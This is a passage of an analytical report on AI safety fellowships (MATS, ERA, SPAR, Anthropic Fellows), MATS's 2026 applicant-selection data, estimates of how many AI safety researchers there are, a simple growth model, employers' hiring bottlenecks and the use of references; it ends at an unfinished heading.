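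Most MATS fellows stay beyond the first 10 to 12 weeks. They can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepted about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts. According to MATS, 75 of 98 researchers continued in 2025. The extension gives them time to finish papers that they could not complete in a summer. Of the 36 fellows in an earlier four-month extension, 75% published results, though MATS counted forum posts and code as well as papers. For most fellows, MATS is therefore more like the first year of a doctorate than a summer school, and the main programme also serves as a trial for the extension.

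### What mentors gain

When MATS surveyed its unpaid mentors after the winter 2023–24 programme, they most often said they had helped new researchers, gained mentoring experience, advanced AI safety in general or advanced their own projects. Their own projects were the biggest disappointment, as many fewer mentors reported advancing them than had hoped to. MATS thought first-time mentors had expected too much of a ten-week programme.

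Of the mentors who answered, 74% said mentoring took time from projects they would otherwise have pursued, and 95% said an additional fellow would have slowed their own work. They still gave the programme an average of 8.2 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it to other researchers, compared with the fellows' 9.2.

Some individual answers are more informative than the averages. One mentor said a project on testing interpretability methods would not have happened otherwise. Another found someone to hire for a research agenda. A third expected to take two or three CHAI interns the following summer instead of one or two, and thought the winter programme had brought this forward by three to six months. That is a gain because each new mentor can train several people. But one mentor doubted they had made much difference to their own fellows. They assumed that without them the programme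 would have had two fewer places, and that the two people who missed out might well have been other mentors' fellows.

By winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors had applied to MATS. Together they asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80. It chose among the mentors with help from experts in different parts of the field. This was a considerable change from 2022, when MATS considered mentors' time its limiting constraint, although the number of applicants doesn't show how many would have mentored well.

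### SPAR, ERA and the Anthropic Fellows Program

Other fellowships divide the work in the same way, but with different amounts of time and money. SPAR is part-time and remote, while ERA runs a full-time fellowship similar to MATS in Cambridge, England.

| Programme | Length | Time per week | Pay | Place | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | 40 hours | $6,400 a month | Berkeley or London, remote in exceptional cases | About 120 fellows in summer 2026 |
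| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks | Full time | £10,000 in total | Cambridge, England | More than 200 fellows over all its programmes so far |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months | 5–20 hours | None | Remote | More than 130 projects |

ERA also provides a mentor and research management, and offers its best fellows funded positions of six months or more afterwards. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* gives a total of more than 200 people over several years, so MATS reaches many more people in a year.

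SPAR takes the most people per round of the three. It said it expected to accept over 200 people for more than 80 projects in autumn 2025. At the same ratio, the 130 projects it announced for spring 2026 would have room for about 325. The hours in the table come from SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. Mentors give two to ten hours a week, so a SPAR project can take as much of a mentor's time as a MATS fellowship, even though the newcomer works on it only part-time. But SPAR accepts mentors with roughly the research experience of a late doctoral student or a MATS fellow, so it can draw on people who were learners themselves a year or two earlier. This gives it more mentors, though they are less experienced.

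Anthropic runs its own fellowship, so its fellows learn from the staff of a possible employer. The next round should start in January 2027 and last four months, according to *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a careers notice from USC Viterbi. Applicants need to be strong Python programmers but do not need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. The first round, in 2025, was a six-month, full-time programme. Anthropic did not formally employ the fellows. It aimed for each of them to produce a paper as first or joint first author. Company and non-profit programmes overlap, since Anthropic's researchers also mentor at MATS.

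### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS's mentors used to run much of the selection themselves. In winter 2023–24, individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants, and many set demanding tasks. Neel Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in interpretability. He then admitted 30 people to a month of remote training and kept 10 of them, based mainly on a two-week research sprint. This let him judge real work, but few mentors could do the same for hundreds of applicants. MATS introduced a central review for summer 2026.

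The best evidence on that review is a website of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026, which names no author or publisher. Whoever wrote it had access to MATS's application records and mentors' scores, and its recommendations are for MATS's next cohort, so MATS (2026) probably produced it, though a contractor may have done the work. A reference to an instruction file for Claude suggests that an AI coding assistant helped. Some of the summaries disagree with the tables beneath them, and the tables are safer to rely on.

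The general application took one to two hours and closed on 18 January. According to MATS, further tests and interviews followed until March, with decisions by early April. The applicant numbers at each stage come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
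| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36% |
| Drew interest from a stream, such as an interview or work test | 519 | 24% |
| Made at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

A language model did the first screen, which removed only applicants who clearly fell short. It then graded the remaining applicants' materials, and its scores largely determined whom the mentors saw. (MATS bars applicants from using language models to write their applications, except where a test allows it.) Finally, applicants chose particular streams, and each stream ranked the applicants it wanted. The 63 people who were ranked but received no offer went on a waiting list.

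According to the website's overview, about 600 people reached mentor review, but the detailed count is 804. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three side routes that let people through even though their scores were too low. These routes probably account for part of the gap. The smaller figure may also cover only empirical research, the largest track, for which the detailed count is 638.

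For the empirical track, MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Relevance is 1 if the applicant's research experience directly matches the streams, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. The final score runs from 0 to 4.

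If each part is also scored from 0 to 4, a hypothetical physicist with an excellent research record might get 4 for research skills, reduced to 2.4 because her physics is distant from AI safety. With 2 for machine learning engineering, 3 for software engineering and 4 for mathematics, her technical execution score is 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7. If she gets 3 for soft skills, her total is 0.50 × 2.4 + 0.35 × 2.7 + 0.15 × 3, or about 2.6.

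If her research had been directly relevant, she would have scored 3.4 with the same marks. Even full marks in every other category would have raised her score only to 3.2, so she could not have made up for having worked in physics. MATS does not require previous experience of AI safety, as it tells applicants. But the formula gives a large advantage to people already doing similar research, who are also more likely to enter the field without a fellowship.

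Mentors in interpretability streams gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while mentors in streams working on the control of unsafe models preferred software engineering and soft skills. A single formula has to be a compromise between these preferences. Machine learning engineering has the largest weight within technical execution, but it did not help predict whom mentors would rank.

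*My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, by someone who got into the next cohort, illustrates the effort and luck involved. The writer estimates spending 35 to 40 hours applying, more than half of it on essays for nine streams. Eight rejected the application, and the ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, made an offer. The writer had research experience in mathematics and automated planning but none in machine learning.

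### Whether the scores pick the right people

MATS judged scores by their AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score would give 1.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the formula's AUC for predicting who made a stream's list was 0.82 among all applicants to the empirical track and 0.68 among those who reached mentor review. The first figure is inflated because most people with low scores never reached a mentor who could have chosen them. The second is a fairer test, and it shows that mentors agreed moderately with the formula.

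Agreement with mentors at the application stage does not establish that fellows will do good research. Mentors' scores of fellows' work during the programme are a better measure. MATS asks mentors about fellows' skill in the subject, ability to carry out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. The summer 2026 fellows had no evaluations when the analysis appeared, so the evidence comes from the three previous cohorts, which were chosen through an older selection process.

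Those cohorts took a standard programming test from CodeSignal, which sells coding assessments. The admission and correlation figures below come from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, and the figures in the last column come from MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*.

| Cohort | Coding test: AUC for admission | Coding test: correlation with mentor evaluations | Variation in evaluations explained by all application data |
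|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 (57 fellows) | 8% (57 fellows) |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 (70 fellows) | 34% (67 fellows) |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 (71 fellows) | 26% (55 fellows) |

A correlation of +1 would mean that fellows with higher test scores always had higher evaluations, and 0 that the two had no consistent relationship. Each cohort's correlation is too imprecise to interpret alone, but their average, weighted by cohort size, is about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14 either way. So the test helped to predict who got in, which isn't surprising since the reviewers saw the scores, but it didn't help to predict who did well afterwards.

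### Why a useful test can look useless

MATS recommended that its next round drop the coding test or give it less weight. This recommendation goes a little further than the evidence, which covers only people who were admitted.

A fellowship might have 400 applicants, of whom 100 are good at both programming and research, 100 only at programming, 100 only at research and 100 at neither. If all were admitted, mentors would rate those with both strengths 8, those with one strength 6 and those with neither 4. Among all the applicants, good programmers would average 7 and weak ones 5, so a programming test would be well worth using.

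Suppose the fellowship rejects the people with neither strength, and those with both take jobs at AI companies instead. The fellows are then 100 programmers and 100 researchers, and every one earns a 6. Someone who studied only these fellows would conclude that the test had no value. The weak programmers got in because they were good at research.

Something similar may have happened at MATS. In summer 2025, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, with a correlation of −0.33 for each. This pattern would arise if weaker programmers needed other strengths to get in.

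Selection also narrows the range of scores. In winter 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect coding score, compared with 15% of applicants, and the test can't be used to rank people with perfect scores. If a test correlates at 0.40 with performance among all applicants, but fellows' scores are only a third as spread out, the standard formula for range restriction gives a correlation of about 0.14 among fellows. A correlation that small could easily go undetected in a sample of 60 or 70 people.

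The same difficulty affects a comparison with an outside work test designed by Anthropic. Among 87 applicants who took the test in 2026, the correlation between their results and MATS's own score was only 0.05. But as MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* acknowledges, all of them had already passed several rounds of selection.

The evidence supports a narrower change, which is to stop letting a few points on the coding test decide between applicants who have already cleared the bar. To find out whether the test is useful for excluding people who can hardly program, MATS could give a work test to a random sample of all its applicants, including those it would normally reject. Meanwhile, MATS has changed the coding test. The applicant who joined OpenAI's stream in autumn 2026 had to write checks for a language model's output. They scored 435 out of 600, which seemed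 low compared with others' scores, but were still accepted.

### How much an application can reveal

The last column of the table covers the coding test together with education, technical background and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for criteria such as research independence and publications. If these measures explained 100% of the variation, predictions based on them would match every fellow's evaluation exactly, while at 0% the predictions would be no better than guessing the average for everyone.

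MATS states in its summary that application data explained "at most ~25%", but its own figures include 34% and 26%. The true predictive power is probably lower than either, because a calculation with many inputs and few people will find patterns in pure noise. MATS seems to list five inputs for the first cohort and nine for each of the other two. That many columns of random numbers would be expected to explain about 9%, 14% and 17%. The usual correction for this lowers the three results to roughly zero, 24% and 12%. These are under 25%, but MATS does not mention making a correction.

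The evaluations may be part of the problem. Mentors' marks for the four qualities are mostly correlated, which suggests that mentors form one overall impression of a fellow and score everything accordingly. Some mentors are also presumably more generous than others, and nobody can predict from an application form which kind a fellow will get. The fit between the fellow, the mentor and the project also matters, and nobody knows how good it is until the work starts.

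It is hard to say whether selection has improved. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that average evaluations stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, and concludes that there was no clear jump in quality. That conclusion may understate improvement in winter 2026, when MATS added a partial central review and the share of fellows averaging 8 or more rose to 40%, from 25% in the previous cohort. But MATS also calculated the average differently that winter, and mentors' standards for an 8 may change as the other fellows get better.

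MATS sensibly concludes that it can identify applicants who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the strongest ones is largely guesswork. A narrow rejection is therefore weak evidence about someone's ability, and many of the 63 people on the summer waiting list were probably about as promising as many of the 126 who received offers.

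## How many researchers there are and what limits the number

Estimates of the number of AI safety researchers range from about 600 to nearly 10,000, mainly because some count staff at safety organisations and others count paper authors. A MATS cohort of 120 fellows equals about 20% of the lowest estimate and about 1% of the highest.

### Counting staff

The most widely used figures come from lists of organisations that one person compiled. In 2022 this person estimated that AI safety employed about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and another 100 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. By September 2025 the estimates were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

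To make the newer lists, the compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then guessed from their websites, LinkedIn profiles and publications how many full-time equivalent staff (FTEs) at each worked on safety. The technical list has 68 active organisations with 620 FTEs, including 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic and 31 at METR.

An increase from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of about 26% a year, but part of it probably came from more thorough searching. About 380 of the 620 FTEs are at organisations that already existed in 2022, and the list has another 25 at groups that have since stopped this work. If all these groups had been the same size in 2022 as listed, the field would have had about 400 technical FTEs then and would have grown by only 15% a year since. Most of them were presumably smaller, so the true rate is probably between 15%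 and 26%. Even 26% is slow compared with growth at the AI companies. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year.

People at the listed organisations found both undercounts and overcounts. A CHAI researcher estimated that the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 on the list. Someone at a Cambridge research centre with 25 FTEs on the non-technical list thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. One organisation appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The CHAI researcher expected the lists to undercount overall, because they leave out many Chinese institutes, as well as academics who work on safety in groups that don't use the word.

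The figures for companies may be the furthest off. The technical list counts 85 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a 2026 column, reports 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, made this estimate by searching LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. Its broad definition included temporary fellows, people who report bugs for a reward, and staff who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI objected that the estimate was too low, but none supplied a better one. Using it in place of the lists' figures for these companies would raise the 2025 total from 1,100 to about 1,400.

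Nobody seems to have published a full update for 2026. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, written that year, uses the 2025 lists to put the field at over a thousand people. It also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time AI safety roles. If both figures were right, only about 100 people in the field would never have taken a BlueDot course, which is hard to believe because BlueDot has existed only since 2021. Either the field is much larger than the lists suggest or BlueDot counts jobs that the lists leave out.

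Todd told a reader that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates, which were still unpublished. Based on his knowledge of the organisations, he was fairly confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment, where AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. That range is wide, but it fits the evidence better than 600 does.

### Counting papers and authors

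Publications are another measure of the field's size. With a small grant from BlueDot, a group of researchers had a language model classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. The model used each paper's title and abstract, and classified 2,328 papers as AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
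|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The group then searched the full texts for the names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the group could retrieve (16%) had one. The established organisations and funders were linked to many more papers than before, but most of the growth came from people they did not employ or visibly support.

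Many of the newcomers are probably machine learning academics and their students, who began studying the safety of language models after language models became a popular research topic. They already had supervisors, so they did not need an AI safety fellowship to find one. The group concluded that improving the relevance and quality of existing researchers' work might now be more useful than adding more people.

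The drop from five in nine to 16% somewhat overstates the change. With only nine papers in 2019, reclassifying a single one would move that year's share by 11 percentage points. The search also missed roughly a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 share to only about 17%.

A more serious problem is that the search does not track researchers' careers. If someone learned research through SPAR, started a doctorate at a university that is not on the list and published there without mentioning SPAR, the paper would count as outside work. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and forum posts, where much AI safety research appears. The classifier found only nine papers on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, and five on models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Safety organisations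 care a lot about both subjects, so conference papers understate how much of the field's work is on them.

MATS appeared to have led the most papers, 48, followed by Mila, the Montreal institute, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The method favoured MATS and Mila because it credited a fellowship such as MATS even if the paper named it only in the acknowledgements, and sometimes credited Mila when its members had only helped. A company got credit only if its own staff led the work. If every affiliation is counted, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

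Safety papers at these conferences acknowledge Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, far more often than any other philanthropic funder. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute. Even so, only about 5% of the papers acknowledge it. Coefficient's money is central to the fellowships and advice services, so some of the other papers may have benefited indirectly, for instance through a fellowship it paid for.

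A second classification shows similar growth. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covered 69,290 papers at ten conferences and found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. This makes the trend more credible, but both projects used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which may make the same mistakes. Silva also ran a sample through a Google model. The two models' decisions on whether to keep a paper for closer study as safety or ethics research matched for 98% of papers. Their results matched less well on whether the subject was central to a paper or only mentioned in passing.

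The total depends more on how safety is defined than on these errors. Silva counted 2,182 safety papers under a definition centred on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. Silva objects that this definition leaves out the harm AI does to Black people, whom none of those papers' abstracts mentioned. Adding the papers on discrimination, privacy and similar harms, which Silva classed as AI ethics, would nearly triple the total to 6,408. A narrower definition would reduce it, since only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with control, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risks. A reader who thinks these subjects matter most will find far fewer than 1,282 relevant papers a year.

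The highest estimate comes from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which counted authors at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using a broader definition than Silva's, it found 9,634 people whose relevant papers were all about safety. But 8,401 of them had written only one such paper, and many of these were probably co-authors who helped with one project and then returned to other work.

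That leaves 1,233 people who had written at least two papers on safety and none on ethics, about twice the 620 technical FTEs on the list of organisations. Another 2,328 repeat authors had published on both subjects or combined them. The two counts overlap only partly, because some of these people have moved on since 2020 and many staff at safety organisations never publish at conferences. A reasonable estimate is that one thousand to a few thousand people do technical safety research regularly, and that several thousand more have tried it.

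### A simple model of growth

If newcomers learn from mentors, the speed at which the field can grow depends on how many mentors it has. A simple model is

yearly growth = s × k × p − d

where s is the share of researchers who mentor, k is the number of newcomers each mentor takes in a year, p is the share of newcomers who stay in the field and d is the share of existing researchers who leave each year.

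Suppose that a fifth of researchers mentor, each takes three newcomers a year, 60% of newcomers stay, and 10% of researchers leave each year. A field of 600 people would then have 120 mentors and 360 newcomers, of whom 216 would stay. Sixty researchers would leave, so the field would gain 156 people, or 26%. At that pace it would double in three years, which is how fast the lists of organisations suggest the real field grew. Nobody has measured these inputs for the whole field, and other combinations would also give 26%, so the match is not evidence that the inputs are right.

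| Inputs | Yearly growth | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2, k = 3, p = 0.6, d = 0.1 | 26% | 3.0 |
| Two newcomers per mentor instead of three | 14% | 5.3 |
| Half as many researchers mentor | 8% | 9.0 |
| Half as many newcomers stay | 8% | 9.0 |
| Half as many researchers leave | 31% | 2.6 |

If each mentor takes two newcomers instead of three, the number of newcomers who stay falls by a third, but growth falls by nearly half because just as many researchers leave as before. Growth also depends on retention, which is easy to overlook. A programme that keeps experienced researchers from burning out leaves the field larger without training anyone, and some of the researchers it keeps are mentors who can train newcomers.

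Fast growth can also slow later growth, because new researchers usually need some years before they can supervise others. If the field of 600 doubled in three years and none of the new researchers were ready to mentor, the 120 existing mentors would make up only a tenth of the field, and growth would drop to 8% a year. SPAR partly avoids this by accepting recent fellows as mentors.

One grantmaker has estimated that most AI safety organisations can grow by only 10% to 30% a year while still giving new staff adequate mentorship. The grantmaker doubted that better methods, such as having newcomers advise one another, would more than double that rate. The grantmaker also suggested that more mentors could come from people who learn to do research in any part of machine learning with good supervision and then move to AI safety, although this would take three to five years. The model leaves out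 such people because, in it, every newcomer learns from someone already in the field, but the conference papers suggest that a lot of recent growth has come from outside.

The model also assumes that there is a job for everyone who wants to stay, and the number of fellows makes this doubtful. Kairos and Constellation, which also trains newcomers, estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. If the field has 1,100 people, loses 10% of them a year and grows by 26%, it takes on about 400 people a year, or one for every five fellows, even if nobody enters by any other route. At the same rates, a field of 3,000 people takes on about 1,080, or roughly one for every two fellows. The true ratio may be better than either, since someone who does two fellowships in a year may count twice, and some fellows are students who are not looking for a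 job yet. But unless the field is much larger than the published counts, the fellowships are training people faster than employers are hiring them.

### What employers find scarce

In late 2025, John Teichman, working for MATS Research, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. They described many talented junior researchers trying to enter the field and too few senior people to supervise them. Even an organisation with money to hire may hold back, because each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well.

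Senior researchers who can supervise others are scarce, so employers look for candidates who can work almost unsupervised from the start. They rely heavily on assessments by people who have worked with those candidates. Hiring this way makes the shortage worse over time, because junior researchers who do not get a first job do not go on to become supervisors.

Some of the larger organisations had people who could have supervised more staff but could not get approval for the posts. At the frontier AI companies, safety research is separate from building safety measures into products. The product work requires senior software engineers who can make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions. The companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing staff, and a fellow with three months of research experience is a weak candidate for them.

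In policy work, by contrast, interviewees met technically strong candidates who did not know which government agencies exist or how a rule gets made. The interviewees thought that people learn this mainly by working in government. Teichman held fewer interviews on policy, so this finding is less certain.

Mentors for fellowships seem easier to find than permanent supervisors, since MATS has had more offers of mentorship than it could use. A researcher may be glad to supervise someone for two hours a week over three months, but hiring that person means managing them for years and finding the money to pay them. The main bottleneck for newcomers may now come after the fellowship, a view EA Funds shares.

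Interviewees expected automation to reduce the number of junior posts further. They thought demand would fall within two to five years for people who mainly write code and run experiments to someone else's plan. Some teams at frontier companies said they had completely changed how they worked in three years and were moving towards AI agents that build whole features. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they could recognise and correct bad designs, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite.

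At the time of the interviews, employers still strongly preferred what MATS calls "iterators", who can quickly test ideas within an established line of research. But most of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. They thought research taste, the ability to find promising questions and decide what to work on without constant guidance, was perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach.

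The findings summarise the impressions of interviewees MATS chose. MATS matches newcomers with mentors, so a finding that experienced mentors are scarce suits it. The prediction that employers will need fewer juniors is somewhat more credible because it goes against MATS's interest in training them. When a reader asked how well the predictions in a similar 2024 MATS report had held up, Teichman replied that nobody had formally checked. He thought the categories had lasted but that demand was shifting between them.

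### Whether research judgement will stay scarce

The employers expected AI to take over execution and leave judgement to people, and the benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) soon tested this directly. It divides research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and measures the last two on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts.

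In each attempt, a person or an AI model acts as the researcher, who proposes experiments and decides what to conclude from them. The same separate coding agent always writes the code and reports the results, so a good programmer can't score well with poor ideas. The researcher has 120 hours in total and 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Oxford, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

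Human and AI researchers can be compared by how much computing they need to reach the same score. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts on the tasks it attempted (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

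The employers gave their interviews just as this acceleration began, and part of what they expected to stay scarce is now easy to get. They may still be right about choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't test because it gives every researcher the problem. It also gives them a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. The experts had worked with the score, so this comparison is unfair to the model, and with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, a halving equals only three months of progress at the recent rate. But much safety research has no score at all. For example, nobody can look up whether a model that behaves well in tests would deceive its users later.

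The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and ignored any improvement smaller than that. But Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. It looks like better instructions or training could correct this habit.

Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, of which 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% modified part of one. Forty hours of computing on a fixed problem may not be enough to show whether people are more inventive than the models.

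For mentorship, the results mainly affect what newcomers should practise. Models are already better than experts at designing experiments, a skill that interns and fellows learn much faster than choosing projects. Newcomers still need to understand experiments well enough to notice when a model has drawn a conclusion its evidence doesn't support, but a mentor could now let a model suggest the next experiment and use more of the weekly meeting to discuss whether the question is worth answering.

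AI could speed up or slow down the field's growth. If it saved mentors enough time to take four newcomers a year instead of three, growth in the model above would rise from 26% to 38%. If employers also cut junior posts so that only 30% of newcomers stayed, growth would fall to 14%. The amount of research could still increase faster than before, because each researcher could direct many more experiments.

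## References and who gets chosen

If a team with room for one junior researcher makes a bad hire, a senior researcher may spend a year supervising someone who cannot work alone, while better candidates take jobs elsewhere. Employers therefore rely heavily on references, meaning assessments by people who have worked with the candidate.

### Why a colleague's word counts

In late 2025, employers and funders told MATS Research that they gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, and to a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. This is understandable, because a paper with five authors shows little about who had the idea or how often the first author got stuck and needed help, while a mentor who met the first author every week knows both.

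Interviewees got little from ordinary academic letters, because every professor calls their students brilliant. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates can work independently. If a professor praises all 20 and also 72 of the others, only 22% of the people praised can work independently, compared with 20% of all candidates. A stricter mentor might praise 8 of the others and only 16 of the 20, missing four good candidates, but 67% of the people praised can work independently. To benefit from the stricter mentor's praise, an employer has to know that the mentor is strict, and usually learns this by knowing the mentor.

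Vetting strangers also takes time. Alex Altair, who recently chose people for the research team Dovetail, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it is much easier to consider someone he already knows than "a random person from the internet".

Even a good mentor's reference can mislead. Some of the employers thought three months was often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision, which the mentor provides. Employers also rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done, so their confidence in references is largely untested.

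### Referees in MATS's application records

Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 could name up to two referees, whom an AI system sorted by type. Mentors could read the references when ranking applicants. The table, from MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, compares the share of applicants who made at least one stream's ranked list.

| Where a referee worked | Applicants with such a referee | Share who made a list | Share of all other applicants who made a list |
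|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| University, in AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| University, in social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| AI or machine learning industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| University, in another science or technical subject | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

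According to MATS's written summary, referees from government and industry were associated with lower success, but the table shows this only for referees from non-AI industries.

Part of the gap in the top row arises because MATS asks for references at the second stage, so people who left early often have none on record. Of the 412 applicants without a reference, only three made a list. Leaving out those 412 raises the 7.2% to 8.9%, but the gap is still large.

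The more serious confounder is that people with a referee at an AI safety organisation have usually worked with that organisation, so they are likely to have done the relevant research that MATS's scoring formula rewards and mentors want. They might have made a list just as often if nobody had read their references.

Among applicants to the empirical track who reached mentor review, the share with a safety referee was modestly higher for those who made a list than for those who did not, by about 14 percentage points. (MATS counts 791 applicants here but 638 in its stage-by-stage count, probably because some people applied to several tracks.) Having a safety referee predicted who made a list with an AUC of 0.568, where 0.5 is guessing. A model using the number and types of referees reached 0.63, but it contained only reference data, so it cannot show whether referees improve on the application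 score as a predictor.

For the previous cohort, in winter 2026, MATS could also compare fellows' referees with mentors' later scores. According to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 32 fellows with a referee at a safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of only one point, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

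MATS then checked 59 of these fellows for whom it also had reviewers' scores. Those scores explained 18.3% of the variation in mentor evaluations, and adding whether a fellow had a referee who worked in AI safety did not change that figure. The reviewers had apparently already picked up anything useful in the referee's workplace, perhaps when they scored applicants' motivation to work on AI safety.

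Fellows with a referee in academic machine learning scored lower than the rest (7.18 against 7.67). Each fellow had only two referees, so those who named a professor had less room to name a safety researcher. This gap may therefore partly reflect the one between fellows with and without a safety researcher as a referee, and it doesn't show that professors recommend weaker people.

All these figures concern where the referees worked, not what they wrote. Employers say they care about the content, such as whether a strict supervisor considers someone one of the best, but MATS has not tested that. In its overview, MATS still recommends showing reviewers more prominently whether an applicant has a referee at a safety organisation. This looks like a mistake, because reviewers would reward the same experience twice and disadvantage applicants without contacts.

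### Recommendation letters in medicine

American hospitals use recommendation letters to help choose residents, the new doctors they train in a specialty. *Applicant Factors and Residency Performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis, combined 151 studies covering 84,421 residents. Measures of what applicants already knew correlated moderately to strongly with their later knowledge and skill. Letters and interviews were less useful. The meta-analysis also found too little research on them, given how much programmes rely on them to judge communication and interpersonal skills.

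This gives AI safety employers a reason to be less sure of their referees, but not much of an alternative. AI safety has no equivalent of doctors' national exams, and MATS's coding test did not help to predict which fellows did well. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to letters, because knowledge tests are naturally good at predicting later knowledge. Programmes had also already used letters to choose many of the residents, which can make letters look less predictive than they are, just as selection can for a coding test.

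A letter from a stranger may also be worth less than a call to a former colleague. In *Evaluation of the Current Perspectives on Letters of Recommendation for Residency Applicants*, Shultz, Mahabir and colleagues (2012) surveyed 71 directors of plastic surgery programmes, of whom 28 replied. On a five-point scale, the directors gave an average rating of only 2.9 to the idea that letters were a realistic way to compare applicants. Yet most thought that knowing the author made a letter stronger. The AI safety employers agree, but both groups were describing what persuades them, which may not predict good work.

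This preference disadvantages applicants who lack the right contacts. *Mentorship in a changing dermatology landscape* warns that letters from academic dermatologists may carry more weight, and that applicants from well-known institutions can get them more easily. An equally able applicant at a medical school without a dermatology programme may have nobody suitable to ask.

### Whether references close the field

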